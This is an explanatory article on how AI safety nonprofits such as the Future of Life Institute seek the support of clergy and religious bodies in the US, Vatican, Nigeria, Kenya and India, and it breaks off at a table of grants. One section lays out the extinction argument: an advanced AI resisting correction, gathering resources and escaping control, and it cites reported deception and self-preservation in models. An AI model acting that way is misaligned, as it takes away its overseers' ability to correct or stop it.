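# How AI safety organizations seek the support of religious leaders and communities

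## What safety organizations want from religious communities

Since about 2024, several secular nonprofits that warn of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have sought the support of clergy, denominations and religious scholars. These AI safety organizations focus mainly on severe harm from advanced AI and, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic, do not build it. They hold workshops with bishops and imams, fund study courses, promote open letters and give pastors sermon material. Much of this outreach is in the United States and at the Vatican, with smaller efforts in Britain, Nigeria, Kenya and India. The groups' requests range from a moral ban on certain machines to a letter about a clause in a defense bill.

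### The organizations involved

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its work as reducing extreme risks from transformative technologies, including AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. The physicist Max Tegmark is its president, and Will Jones leads its work with religions. On its page about that work, *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, FLI says it will help religious groups voice their own hopes and concerns about AI and will work with them to resist the harms. Tegmark made a more specific request at the Vatican in October 2024, when he urged the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between AI tools that help people and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a human expert.

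The Alliance for Secure AI, a Washington nonprofit that began work in 2025, tries to educate the public about the risks of advanced AI and convenes a coalition of clergy. A draft of the coalition's web page, *Faith Leaders for Secure AI*, offers them a handbook with sermon starters, an eight-week course for small groups, a short monthly digest and a place on a list of signatories. Members do not have to raise money, endorse a party or speak in public.

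Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works on legislation. Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded it in late 2023. *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* describes ARI's work as covering current harms, national security and emerging risks, so extinction is at most one of its concerns. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much AI safety work, recommended $3 million for ARI over two years and categorized the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. In November 2025, ARI publicized a letter in which faith leaders opposed federal preemption, which would stop US states from making or enforcing their own AI laws. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, by TIME correspondent Chow (2025), counts 43 signatories.

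The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a security think tank, and AI and Faith, a membership organization with religious roots, run a project that FLI supports. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) announced the project and its plan to write teaching materials on AI for pastors, imams and religious educators, and to test them in evangelical churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. IST's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* lists a member from the Alliance for Secure AI.

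### The argument from the AI race to extinction

Behind this work lies a secular argument about extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all human beings. Not every group presses it on clergy, but it explains the urgency. In plain steps it runs like this:

1. Companies are racing to build AGI. A company that slows down loses ground to its rivals, so none has much reason to stop alone.
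2. An AGI could do AI research. With its help, developers might soon reach superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human beings at nearly all intellectual tasks.
3. Developers train these systems on data and feedback and do not write their goals line by line. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make sure that a very capable system wants what its makers intended.
4. A system with almost any goal will pursue it better if it keeps running and gathers resources. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, and if it is more capable than its overseers it may succeed. That is loss of control: people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their wishes.
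5. A system that nobody can stop, and that places no value on human survival, might kill everyone, either to remove an obstacle or as a side effect of taking what people need to live.

Versions of this already appear in church publications. *God, Humanity and AI*, from the Trans-European Division of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, flatly claims that superhuman autonomous systems would be uncontrollable by nature. It cites a study that found early warning signs in advanced models, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It also describes a slower route, in which people hand over control gradually, without a sudden leap in capability, and lists dangers that do not depend on the extinction argument: mass unemployment, biological and cyber attacks, automated armies and the concentration of power.

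Some steps in the argument have stronger evidence than others. Anyone can observe the race. Deception in tests suggests that a system may try to evade its overseers, but doesn't show whether it could succeed against people watching for it. The claim that losing control would lead to everyone's death rests on reasoning alone, since no one can test it by experiment. In May 2023, hundreds of AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures are good evidence that informed people take the risk seriously, but not of how large the risk is.

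Much of the outreach relies on concerns that don't depend on extinction. A believer who doubts that AI could cause human extinction can still worry about a company being unable to control its product, and so want most of what the safety organizations want.

### Outreach, company consultations and the churches' own statements

News reports on religion and AI often run together three activities that have different organizers and different aims.

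Safety nonprofits approach clergy about whether, and how fast, anyone should build very powerful AI, while AI companies mostly consult religious leaders about how a product should behave. "These are not questions a lab can answer," the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said at the Vatican in 2026 (Associated Press, *To Make AI Morally Good, Tech Companies Are Turning to Religion*, 2026). That spring, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several religions in New York at a round table called the Faith-AI Covenant. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva body that also works on extremism and human trafficking, organized the meeting, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Religious leaders can help improve a chatbot's moral judgment at such a meeting without anyone asking whether the company should build its successor.

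Religious bodies also speak about AI independently. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, a 40,000-word encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on AI. Olah stood beside him at its launch, but Leo wrote in it that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine the morality, according to Anadolu's *Inside Pope Leo’s AI warning and the Vatican’s challenge to Big Tech*. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August 2026, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement that autumn, according to a column published by Mint.

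Some gatherings don't fit well under any of these headings. The American Security Foundation convened religious leaders in Rome in October 2025. Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, signed a joint statement on AI ethics there, as he recounts in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI* (2026). The foundation also sponsored a summit in Athens the following May. The foundation's executive director, Meredith Potter, wants the leaders of the world's 6 billion people of faith to press AI makers to accurately reflect the good that religion does, according to Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026). This concern about how AI portrays religion differs from concern about losing control of AI.

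Some of the same people also take part in more than one of these efforts. Gerrit Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, opened the Athens summit. Six months earlier, he spoke in Salt Lake City at a meeting coordinated by an FLI-supported group. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, belongs to a Vatican working group on AI and sits on the steering committee of the IST project. A letter on AI from evangelical leaders to President Trump, whose first signatory is the Rev. Johnnie Moore, appears at an FLI web address under the title *Christianity in the Age of AI*. It was launched in May 2025 at an event where Tegmark spoke and Jones moderated.

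It helps to know who called the meeting behind a statement, who paid and who wrote the text. Otherwise a reader may credit a nonprofit with something a church would have said anyway, or assume a church spoke unprompted when a nonprofit helped bring about its letter.

### The case for outreach

Safety organizations make the practical argument that most people are religious and trust their clergy, and that some legislators listen to clergy, so clergy who understand the danger can help pass laws that engineers and think tanks cannot. FLI also argues that it is unfair that the people now deciding AI's future hold beliefs most of the world does not share.

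FLI says about 84% of people follow a traditional religion but gives no source. The figure matches a Pew Research Center estimate for 2010. Pew's newer estimate, published in June 2025, is that about 76% of the world's people had a religious affiliation in 2020. Potter's figure of 6 billion is nearly the same share of a world population of a little over 8 billion. Affiliation means only that a person names a religion in a census or survey, and many who do so never hear a sermon.

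The claim that religious leaders are trusted is harder to establish. The Institute for Security and Technology calls them "among the most trusted voices in many communities," but in Gallup's survey of professions in late 2024, about 30% of Americans rated the honesty and ethics of clergy as high or very high, against 76% for nurses. This national average includes people of no religion, so it cannot refute a claim about "many communities." Someone who attends a mosque in Oakland may trust her imam whatever the rest of the country thinks of clergy. It is unclear whether people who trust a religious leader about grief or marriage would also trust that leader's forecast about AI.

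The usual evidence that faith leaders influence legislators is a remark by Chris MacKenzie, ARI's vice president of communications. He told Chow that some members of Congress, "especially on the right, are really guided by their faith," and that faith leaders have a real impact on them. MacKenzie has an interest in saying so, but Chow also reports stronger evidence. Members of the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists and religious leaders, set up a working group that shaped the final text of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions, which protects children from chatbots. This is evidence that religious advocates can shape a law on a subject where their standing is obvious, but it is weak evidence that they could do the same on superintelligence. Access to the president does not guarantee influence either. Sixteen months after the evangelical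 leaders wrote to him, Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in," as Christian (2026) reports in *Experts*, an article for the Catholic service OSV News.

The Future of Life Institute's boldest claim is that people in the "halls of AI power" either reject the idea of god or talk about god as something humans can create, and that momentous decisions rest on "extremely unrepresentative beliefs." It cites no survey of laboratory staff. The related complaint that religions have had little say has some support. Mint's *AI is changing religion and religions are trying to change AI*, from October 2026, describes the leading models as coming out of laboratories in Silicon Valley and China "without much religious input." The company consultations of 2026 have begun to give religions more say, at least over how chatbots behave.

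Fairness is nonetheless the soundest part of the case, because it doesn't depend on clergy being trusted or senators being devout. If a technology might kill everyone, then everyone has a claim to be heard about it. But a safety organization that argues this way has to accept what it hears, including from pastors who want their communities to use AI. The Rev. Adolphus Lacey, a Baptist pastor in Brooklyn, also wants religious communities included when AI builders make decisions, but in *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter* (2026) he implores his fellow clergy to start using AI tools now because he worries that Black communities will be left behind.

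### The case against

One objection to this outreach is that the staff who do it could spend the time with legislators instead, which matters to anyone who expects AGI within a few years. The organizations are small, and FLI names Jones in six of the nine events with religious leaders that it lists for 2024 and 2025. The IST project took about a year to produce one Christian and one Muslim curriculum, which it tried out with eight local partners, according to AI and Faith and IST's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*. When the project began, IST's Elizabeth Vish called the next two years critical for how AI will shape the world, and the plan set aside the first of those years for building trust and writing materials. The reply is that religious leaders can reach many more people than a small staff can, provided they pass the message on. Twenty-five African bishops and archbishops attended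 one two-day consultation in Nairobi with FLI's support, and each of them oversees clergy whom no nonprofit could visit one by one.

They may also pass on a different message. The Alliance's draft page for pastors discusses personhood, work, surveillance and justice, but not extinction. The Word & Wisdom Coalition (2025), whose members signed the letter against preemption that ARI publicized, told Congress that their call was "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos." The letter suited ARI, which aimed to defend state laws. For an organization that wants nobody to build superintelligence, it helps only a neighboring cause, and its signers explicitly said they were not asking for a halt. Defenders of outreach can fairly answer that state AI laws are worth having in any case and that alliances have to start somewhere. But an organization risks counting signatures on child safety or state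 law as support for its views on extinction.

The remaining objection is the moral one that safety organizations treat religion as a tool. Some of their language invites this criticism. A heading on The Alliance for Secure AI's page reads "Pulpits reach where policy can't," and IST planned to "channel those voices into policy conversations." A pastor could reasonably conclude that the nonprofit has already settled on its message and needs someone to deliver it. FLI has a partial defense, since it has published guest essays by Hindu, Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist writers, several of whom pursue questions of their own. The Catholic contributor insists that objective moral truths exist, and the Muslim contributor wants people to keep the option of refusing AI in their institutions and daily lives. The real test would be how FLI responded to a religious body that studied the matter and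 concluded that AGI was welcome, which these essays don't show.

### From 2023 to late 2026

- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement on extinction.
- March 2024: ARI begins public work, as Carson and Gastfriend (2024) declare in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*.
- May to November 2024: FLI publishes its first guest essay from a religious writer, holds a multifaith workshop in Cambridge with a university research center, and co-organizes a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja.
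- May and June 2025: Evangelical leaders write to Trump about AI. The Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025), a group of faith leaders, asks Congress to drop a federal moratorium on state AI laws.
- September 2025: At a Vatican workshop, Tegmark and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell take part in drawing up an appeal to Pope Leo. It calls for moral red lines, that is, kinds of AI that nobody may build, and superintelligence is one of them.
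- October and November 2025: IST and AI and Faith announce their project, and faith leaders send Congress the letter against preemption.
- April and May 2026: The Faith-AI Covenant round table meets, and Leo's encyclical appears.
- June 2026: The Alliance for Secure AI schedules the first online meeting of its clergy coalition. The event page, *Virtual Convening*, shows 59 people registered.

Company heads signed the 2023 statement but kept racing to develop AI. Christian reports that in September 2026, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all urged a slowdown. Close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies also signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development. Green told Christian that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and that others should respect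 their judgment.

On September 28, Father Brendan McGuire, a former Silicon Valley executive who is now a parish priest, addressed the priests of the Archdiocese of Los Angeles. Angelus News reported in *Silicon Valley’s Fr. Brendan McGuire tells LA priests to engage with AI* that he told them "we can't ignore" the concerns of alarmed technology workers. He thought human extinction was neither probable nor impossible, but he did not want to wait to find out how likely it was, and he called for a slowdown. McGuire had helped shape the document that governs Anthropic's Claude models, so the priests heard the extinction argument from a colleague with ties to an AI company rather than from a safety nonprofit.

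This makes the nonprofits' work easier, since they no longer have to persuade a bishop that serious people have this fear, but it also means they no longer control the argument. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in Orangeburg, South Carolina, with a congregation of about 150, told the columnist published in Mint that he hears more anxiety about AI than about anything else in roughly fifty years of preaching. He has included AI in a sermon on the Book of Revelation. But he agrees with Trump that America should not slow down and risk letting China get ahead.

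## Choosing which religious bodies to approach and through whom

A safety organization that wants a religion's support has to find someone who can give it. Religions differ in who may speak for them, so the same kind of meeting may not settle a matter in every tradition. Most of the available information about these choices comes from FLI's meetings, because FLI lists them publicly and several of its religious partners have published their own accounts.

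### Who can speak for a religion

| How authority works | Examples | Who can commit the body | A way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hierarchy | Catholic Church, Latter-day Saints | The pope, or the church's senior leaders | An official or adviser whom those leaders already trust |
| Self-governing congregations | Baptists | Each congregation, for itself | Pastors one at a time, or materials that any pastor can use |
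| A federation of churches | All Africa Conference of Churches | Its officers, as far as the members allow | The head office first, then the member churches |
| Scholars | Judaism, Sunni Islam | No single office | Respected scholars and the institutes where they teach |

A relationship with the leaders of a hierarchical church has the widest reach. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has nearly 32,000 congregations in 195 countries, and its leaders set common rules for its use of AI. Deseret News (2025) reported that at a conference in November 2025, the apostle Gerrit Gong said the church does not use AI-generated images of Jesus Christ and asks speakers at its general conference not to draft their messages with AI. No Baptist body can impose such rules on local churches. But the few leaders of a hierarchical church can also refuse, and many groups want their attention.

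Self-governing congregations are harder to approach. Adolphus Lacey and Joseph Hutchinson, the pastors in Brooklyn and South Carolina, are both Baptists, but neither speaks for the other, and no Baptist office could settle a question about AI for both. A curriculum such as the one that AI and Faith and IST are writing suits these congregations well because a pastor can adopt it without anyone's permission.

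Federations have less power than their size suggests. The All Africa Conference of Churches' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 217 churches, national councils, theological colleges and Christian organizations as members. The World Council of Churches, based near Geneva, has 356 member churches with more than 580 million Christians. The officers of such a body can call a meeting or publish a paper, but the member churches keep their own doctrine and government, so the membership figure indicates possible reach rather than agreement.

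A rabbi or a Muslim jurist has authority over the people who accept his or her learning. An organization can approach such scholars individually, or it can approach a body that mosques and scholars have set up to deal with the state. One such body is Nigeria's Jama'atu Nasril Islam (JNI), an umbrella group for Muslim organizations, which FLI approached early.

### A guest at the Vatican

At the Builders AI Forum in October 2024, Max Tegmark of FLI asked the Catholic Church to take a stand on AGI. FLI did not organize the forum. The Pontifical Gregorian University, a Jesuit university in Rome, hosts the series at the seat of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the Vatican Gardens. The forum brings together executives, investors and researchers to support AI products that serve the Church's mission, so Tegmark was asking for a halt in front of people who had come to help build AI. It is unclear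 who invited him. Boston College reports that the Jesuit David Nazar and Matthew Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes a Catholic chatbot, chose the participants in the following year's forum.

McLellan, who covered the forum for the Catholic press, reported that Tegmark wanted the Church to call for a pause on AGI and superintelligence until someone works out how to control them. In a longer version of the report, which the Diocese of Scranton published, Tegmark cited human cloning as a precedent. He said that cloning could have made a lot of money, but the Church came out against it and it is now illegal everywhere. This overstates the case, because the United States has no federal law against human cloning, the Church was one of many opponents, and cloning never attracted nearly as much investment as AGI has.

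The Catholic speakers had other concerns. Anthony Granado of the US bishops' conference worried about mass job losses but also thought AI could greatly help teach the faith. Father Eric Salobir, a Dominican who chairs a technology foundation's executive committee, hoped to bring virtue ethics into how companies make decisions. McLellan reports no commitment from the Church on AGI. Pope Leo wrote to participants in the 2025 forum that technological innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and that every design choice therefore carries ethical weight. Deseret News found the letter framed on Sanders's office wall.

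FLI got further with the Vatican through a priest, Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. He assembled and led the September 2025 working group that wrote the appeal to Pope Leo, and he included Tegmark in the group.

### Partners in Nigeria and Kenya

In Nigeria, FLI worked from the start through the Institute of Church and Society in Ibadan, which belongs to the Christian Council of Nigeria (CCN), a federation of Protestant churches. The Very Rev. Kolade Fadahunsi directs the institute. In November 2024, it brought CCN and JNI leaders together in Abuja. The Nigerian Tribune names the institute as organizer and FLI as supporter, while FLI says that Will Jones co-organized the meeting.

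The Abuja communiqué suggests that participants saw AI as a useful technology they wanted to catch up with. They called it "value-neutral" because its effects depend on how people govern and apply it. They said that faith communities know too little about AI and that religious leaders have too small a part in policy. They recommended training and reskilling, AI literacy in congregations, and government help with needs such as materials for computerized school exams. The Tribune's report on the communiqué does not mention AGI, loss of control or extinction.

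The tone had changed five months later, when JNI's secretary-general, Professor Khalid Aliyu, spoke in Kaduna on April 17, 2025, for what the partners now called the Nigerian Religious Coalition on Artificial Intelligence. According to the Nigerian Tribune's *JNI, CCN seek involvement of religious bodies for AI development in Nigeria*, he called for a ban on "uncontrollable" AGI that would disempower workers, undermine human relationships or reduce human agency, and warned believers against making AI an idol. The News Agency of Nigeria's *Religious coalition seeks retrospection on questions around AI* (2025) lists FLI as a member of the coalition alongside the two religious bodies, a much larger role than supporting a meeting.

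This is the clearest policy demand to come out of any of FLI's religious partnerships outside the Vatican, but the word "uncontrollable" limits its scope. A company that believes it can control its AGI could accept the sentence as written. The sentence names harms to work, relationships and freedom of action, but doesn't mention deaths.

The coalition went on to launch a report on AI and religion in Lagos in October 2025, as Peoples Daily reported, and to train journalists there the following February, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. In May 2026 it held a press event in Lagos, again with FLI's support. The clergy quoted by Oboh (2026) in *Religious coalition on AI sets AGI agenda for FG* did not agree with one another. Archbishop Adegbemi Adewale of the Methodist Church said that the existential threat of AGI concerned him and his archdiocese. Elder Akaninyene Obot, CCN's treasurer, called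 the pursuit of AGI an economic activity that people have a right to engage in, provided it leaves Nigeria's cultural and religious systems alone. Archbishop Jeremiah Okunlola wanted developers to design AGI so that it would not affect belief in God.

They did agree that religious leaders should be included in AI policymaking. Nigeria's 2024 national AI strategy proposes an ethics expert group with members from universities, industry, government and civil society, and Fadahunsi complained that it left out religious leaders. Auta's *Religious leaders seek inclusion in Nigeria's AI policy, demand ethical safeguards* reports the same demand from the JNI side at another FLI-supported meeting in Abuja. Even the AI safety engineer who spoke there, Faruna Godwin, talked about the scarcity of Nigerian languages in AI systems and the danger of "digital colonisation." FLI's partners have clearly adapted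 the project to their own concerns, which probably explains why it has lasted.

Fadahunsi also helped introduce the Nairobi consultation of July 2025, so the Nigerian partnership may have led to the continental one. The All Africa Conference of Churches (AACC) convened the meeting, and FLI supported it and provided a speaker. FLI describes the 25 attendees as bishops and archbishops. The AACC's *AACC and Future of Life Institute host faith leaders to a consultation* calls them church leaders, which is the safer description.

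Its president, the Rt. Rev. Lydia Neshangwe, opened with a biblical reflection that drew on Ubuntu, an African ethic in which people are human through one another. Jones then described AI's benefits for health care, education, democracy and the climate before warning against AGI. The dangers he listed included concentrated power, catastrophic events, geopolitical instability, loss of human agency and threats to religious leaders themselves. Bishop Valencia Kagbe of Lesotho called it a "Kairos moment," a decisive time for the church to act. AACC's director of programs, the Rev. Lesmore Gibson Ezekiel, had a more immediate worry, that many young people now go to AI for emotional therapy.

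According to the World Council of Churches' *African church leaders explore artificial intelligence* (2025), participants agreed on an ambitious list of next steps: a permanent AACC working group on AI and faith, AI teaching in seminaries, policy briefs for governments and the African Union, and an African ethical framework. It is unclear how much of this has happened. The executive summary of AACC's 2025 report covers eleven programme areas, from climate negotiations to peacebuilding, but does not mention the consultation or the working group. AACC did join other church bodies in Berlin for a symposium on AI, but its theme was digital rights and AI accountability. AACC has 93 staff and other demands on their time, including several wars on the continent, and it is easy to agree to next steps at the end of a two-day meeting.

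### A platform in Haridwar

Hinduism has no central authority, so FLI approached Chinmay Pandya, a leading figure in the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a movement his grandfather founded. Pandya was once a psychiatrist in Britain. *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Pandya, 2024) was FLI's first guest essay from a religious thinker. Sixteen months later, he hosted a conference with FLI at the university in Haridwar where he is pro vice chancellor. The essay seems to have been a sensible, low-commitment way for both sides to find out whether they could work together.

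No other event in the series had nearly as prominent a guest list. The All World Gayatri Pariwar's *Pre Summit Event AI Impact Summit 2026 Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalya* reports more than 200 experts from over 20 countries. The guests included the speaker of the lower house of India's parliament, the state's governor and chief minister, and, from abroad, Stuart Russell, Jones and FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

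The hosts and officials used the platform for their own purposes. The speaker, Om Birla, did say that AI should serve humanity and not become a tool for controlling people, as the Daily Excelsior reported. But the head of the government's AI program described AI as a manifestation of dharma, or righteous duty, in a speech published by the Indian Institute of Public Administration. The organizers' summary begins by presenting AI as a way to spread India's ancient wisdom. It also mentions calls for global frameworks to guide AI, but no limit on AGI or superintelligence. The event did not produce a religious commitment about AGI, if that was the aim, but it did bring FLI's experts before senior politicians five months ahead of a global AI summit in India.

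### An insider's project in Salt Lake City

The Latter-day Saint conference of November 2025 came out of an ongoing project, Organized Intelligence, whose name plays on a Latter-day Saint teaching that God organized eternal intelligences into human spirits. Faith Matters, a Latter-day Saint foundation, runs the project with financial support from FLI. The project's leader, Medlir Mema, teaches international relations at Brigham Young University–Idaho and heads an AI governance program at a Brussels institute, according to Faith Matters' *Medlir Mema*. This background lets him talk to both Latter-day Saints and AI governance specialists in terms they know.

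Mema and Jones co-hosted the conference in the church's office building, which had room for 500 people. TechBuzz News (2025) names eleven supporting organizations, including FLI. The schedule in Faith Matters' *Organized Intelligence* has a panel on threats from advanced AI between sessions on art, discipleship and humanitarian work.

Gong's forty-minute address was the main public result. He criticized the concentration of money and technology in a few companies racing toward AGI, and said that profit-driven companies should not set society's moral compass. He did not ask anyone to stop. If people do achieve AGI or superintelligence, he said, "God is God," and a technology that can be misused may still be worth using. Two weeks earlier, in Rome, he had told religious leaders "We do not fear AI" and warned against both a lack of meaningful regulation and "stifling" overregulation, according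 to an October report in Deseret News (2025). A safety organization could use much of this, but it could not truthfully call Gong an opponent of AGI.

Carl Youngblood, who spoke at the same conference, saw AI quite differently from Gong, who had said that intelligence in its theological sense cannot be artificial. Youngblood heads the Mormon Transhumanist Association, whose members explore what their faith has in common with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of human nature. In *What Is Intelligence?* (Youngblood, 2025), he thanks FLI for helping to gather Latter-day Saint voices, then asks whether AI might be a new way of organizing eternal intelligence, and even whether people might one day recognize their creations as spiritual offspring.

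Most safety researchers would nonetheless welcome Youngblood's practical advice. In Latter-day Saint teaching, the gods gave human spirits a period of probation and more power to those who proved worthy of it. He argues that developers should treat AI the same way, by understanding how a system makes decisions, releasing it in stages, testing it before giving it more autonomy and keeping the ability to intervene. An outsider probably would not have found that argument, and a Latter-day Saint audience already knows the story behind it.

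### A reading group in Washington

In June 2026 FLI's religions team held a small gathering in Washington on Pope Leo's encyclical. Elizabeth Vish, an active member of a local church, and Fatima Faisal Khan, who belongs to a Muslim community, flew in from California. Their account, *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026), is a friendly one, since both work on the IST curriculum project, which FLI funds. They write that participants discussed their own work on the first day and read the encyclical closely on the second, when people from other traditions borrowed from it and also contested it.

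The two women found common ground in the pope's phrase "digital sobriety," which means restraint in using technology designed to capture attention. Khan connected it with Islamic practices of intention and restraint, and Vish with the Christian idea of guarding the mind. They also criticized the idea for making AI a matter of personal habit, when much of what worries them needs national and global policy. They mention no joint statement, but they came away with a shared vocabulary for their curricula and the observation that pastors themselves are lonely and may turn to AI for company.

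### Jewish and Buddhist go-betweens

The Jewish and Buddhist work has relied more on specialists than on large meetings. David Zvi Kalman, who wrote FLI's guest essay on Jewish thought, leads a research team on AI and Judaism at the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research center. Working through scholars suits a tradition in which authority comes from learning, though a team of them is unlikely to produce a single Jewish position on superintelligence.

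Chris Scammell co-founded the Buddhism & AI Initiative, which connects Buddhist practitioners with technologists and contemplation researchers. He was previously chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety company, and has lived in Buddhist monasteries in London, Canada and India, according to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *Religious Leaders and AI Experts Launch Summer Series* (2026). He knows the safety argument from working in the field, and he expresses his concern in Buddhist terms, calling AI a "technology of mind" that threatens human attention and intention. He and Kalman joined Jones on the panel for the forum's first webinar in June 2026.

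### FLI's faith staff

Will Jones, an associate in FLI's Futures program who graduated in English from Cambridge in 2021, does most of the publicly visible work. His role varies by event. In July 2024 he ran a workshop at the Museum of the Bible in Washington, where Christian and Jewish computer scientists, academics and Bible translators discussed what American churches could do about AI. In May 2025 he moderated a panel on AI and religious liberty at the Catholic University of America. He was the main speaker on AGI in Nairobi and gave the welcome in Salt Lake City. Brian Boyd also works on FLI's outreach to religious groups, but FLI's list of events does not name him.

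Jones tends to talk about replacement. In the announcement of the June 2026 webinars, he accuses AI companies of racing to replace people "in work, relationships and decision-making." The Kaduna statement of 2025 objected to AGI on nearly the same three grounds. Aliyu and his colleagues may have chosen that sentence freely from what they heard, or Jones may have picked up the emphasis from them, so the resemblance doesn't establish who wrote it. But a skeptical imam would notice the resemblance, and a coalition that lists FLI as a member ought to be ready to explain it.

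### Whom to send, and to whom

An insider knows which words will persuade the community and stays after visitors leave. Mema and Fadahunsi have kept projects going, which Tegmark's speech in the Vatican could not do. But relying on an insider means giving up control of the message, because an insider answers to his own community first. If that community wants AI literacy or a seat on a government panel, the warning about AGI may get only a brief mention. An outsider like Russell can explain the technical danger with an authority that few clergy have, and the source of the argument is clear. In Nairobi, an African church leader gave the theology and an FLI employee made the case against AGI under his own name, which was a sensible way to combine the two.

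A priest can bring the safety argument into the Church more easily than he can bring the Church's response to AI companies. Father Philip Larrey, a philosophy professor at Boston College who knows Sam Altman, signed FLI's 2023 open letter asking companies for a six-month pause. He told Deseret News that not much had happened since. Some companies will not meet him, and talks with the others rarely lead to practical steps.

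Meetings within one tradition can discuss its teachings in depth, as Youngblood did in arguing from scripture. Several traditions together have more political influence, especially in a country like Nigeria, where a demand from Christians alone would look sectarian. Joint statements need careful wording. The Nigerian Tribune reports that the Kaduna coalition asked everyone to use AI with the "utmost fear of Allah," while the News Agency of Nigeria prints the same line with "piety," a word that a Methodist minister could also use in church.

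Senior religious leaders can set an agenda and draw the attention of journalists and government ministers, while local clergy can reach people who know them personally. Even if an organization starts with senior leaders to save time, someone still has to take an archbishop's agreement to his pastors. CCN's general secretary, Bishop Evans Onyemara, seemed to accept this in Lagos when he reported a call for talks within each member church about AI and that church's doctrinal standards.

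### How the choice goes wrong

Members may carry on as before after their leader speaks. Gong told the Salt Lake City conference that people will not grow spiritually if they let AI write their talks for Sunday worship. At the same conference, Matthew Miles of BYU–Idaho and Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California presented a survey that sorted Latter-day Saints into three groups by their attitude to AI. Between 48% and 80% of each group thought AI appropriate for preparing a talk or lesson. They weren't disobeying Gong, because they answered before he spoke and preparing a talk with AI is different from having AI write it. Still, many members' views differed somewhat from their apostle's on a question of worship, where his authority is strongest. Deseret News (2025) reported in December that a separate survey of 514 Latter-day Saints, conducted for Organized Intelligence, found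 them positive on AI. If Gong called for a halt to AGI, he would be asking many of them to change their minds.

A spokesman may also represent fewer people than he seems to. FLI says the movement Pandya leads has 100 million members but gives no source. Even if the figure is right, most of the world's more than one billion Hindus do not follow him.

Outreach can also miss whole traditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that representatives of the Sikh Coalition, the Baha'i International Community and the Greek Orthodox Archdiocese of America attended the AI companies' round table in New York in 2026. None of the three appears in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) published list of events, which also shows no meeting in Latin America, East Asia or the Middle East. The list is incomplete, since it omits FLI's own Washington gathering, but the gaps are large. They probably arise because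 FLI goes where someone offers an introduction, and a small staff can't easily get one in a tradition where it knows nobody.

The Nigerian coalition has a gap of this kind because CCN does not include the country's Catholic or Pentecostal churches. Those churches belong, through their own blocs, to the much broader Christian Association of Nigeria (CAN). CAN's president and the Sultan of Sokoto co-chair the Nigeria Inter-Religious Council (2025), where Christian and Muslim leaders meet. The clergy in Lagos had noticed the problem, and Onyemara reported that they were talking about taking their position to CAN in case the federal government sets up a commission to control AI.

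## Funding religious projects and the charge of buying support

FLI's grants reach some of the communities that its meetings missed, including Orthodox churches and Muslim scholars in the Middle East. The grants also expose FLI to harsher criticism, because once a religious body takes a safety organization's money, critics can easily attribute its later statements about AI to the funding.

### The terms of the grants

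Nonprofits had until February 2, 2026 to apply for grants of $30,000 to $300,000 under the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects*. Up to $1.5 million was available in total. Projects could last up to three years, but FLI prioritized those that could show results within one. Grantees can spend at most 15% on overhead, meaning the host institution's general running costs. They cannot use the money to lobby, to support political candidates or to advocate positions unrelated to AI.

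Despite the ban on lobbying, a grantee can still teach congregations or officials that AGI is dangerous, because US tax law treats lobbying mainly as an attempt to influence specific legislation. FLI lists "policy efforts" among the things it would fund.

FLI chose 16 projects, but it is unclear how much each received. The average grant was at most about $94,000, which assumes that FLI spent the whole $1.5 million. It promised only "up to" that sum, and at first it pays just the first year of a longer grant. If every grantee got the $30,000 minimum, the total would be $480,000. FLI had expected most applicants to ask for $100,000 to $150,000, so many grantees probably got less than they might have hoped for. In *One theologian's work on a Catholic approach to AI*, Brian Boyd, FLI's faith liaison in the United States, told Camosy that he wished FLI had had ten times the money to give.

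Amounts for some earlier grants are public. The Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $174,000 for the Latter-day Saint project Organized Intelligence. Its *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) lists $242,981, probably for the curriculum project with AI and Faith. These are large sums for a small project, but other funders of religious work on AI spend far more. Deseret News reports that the Lilly Endowment, an Indiana foundation, gave a center at the University of Notre Dame $50 million to develop a Christian ethical framework for AI. That is 33 times the most FLI could have spent on all 16 projects.

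### What the grantees plan to do

| Tradition | Projects | Planned work |
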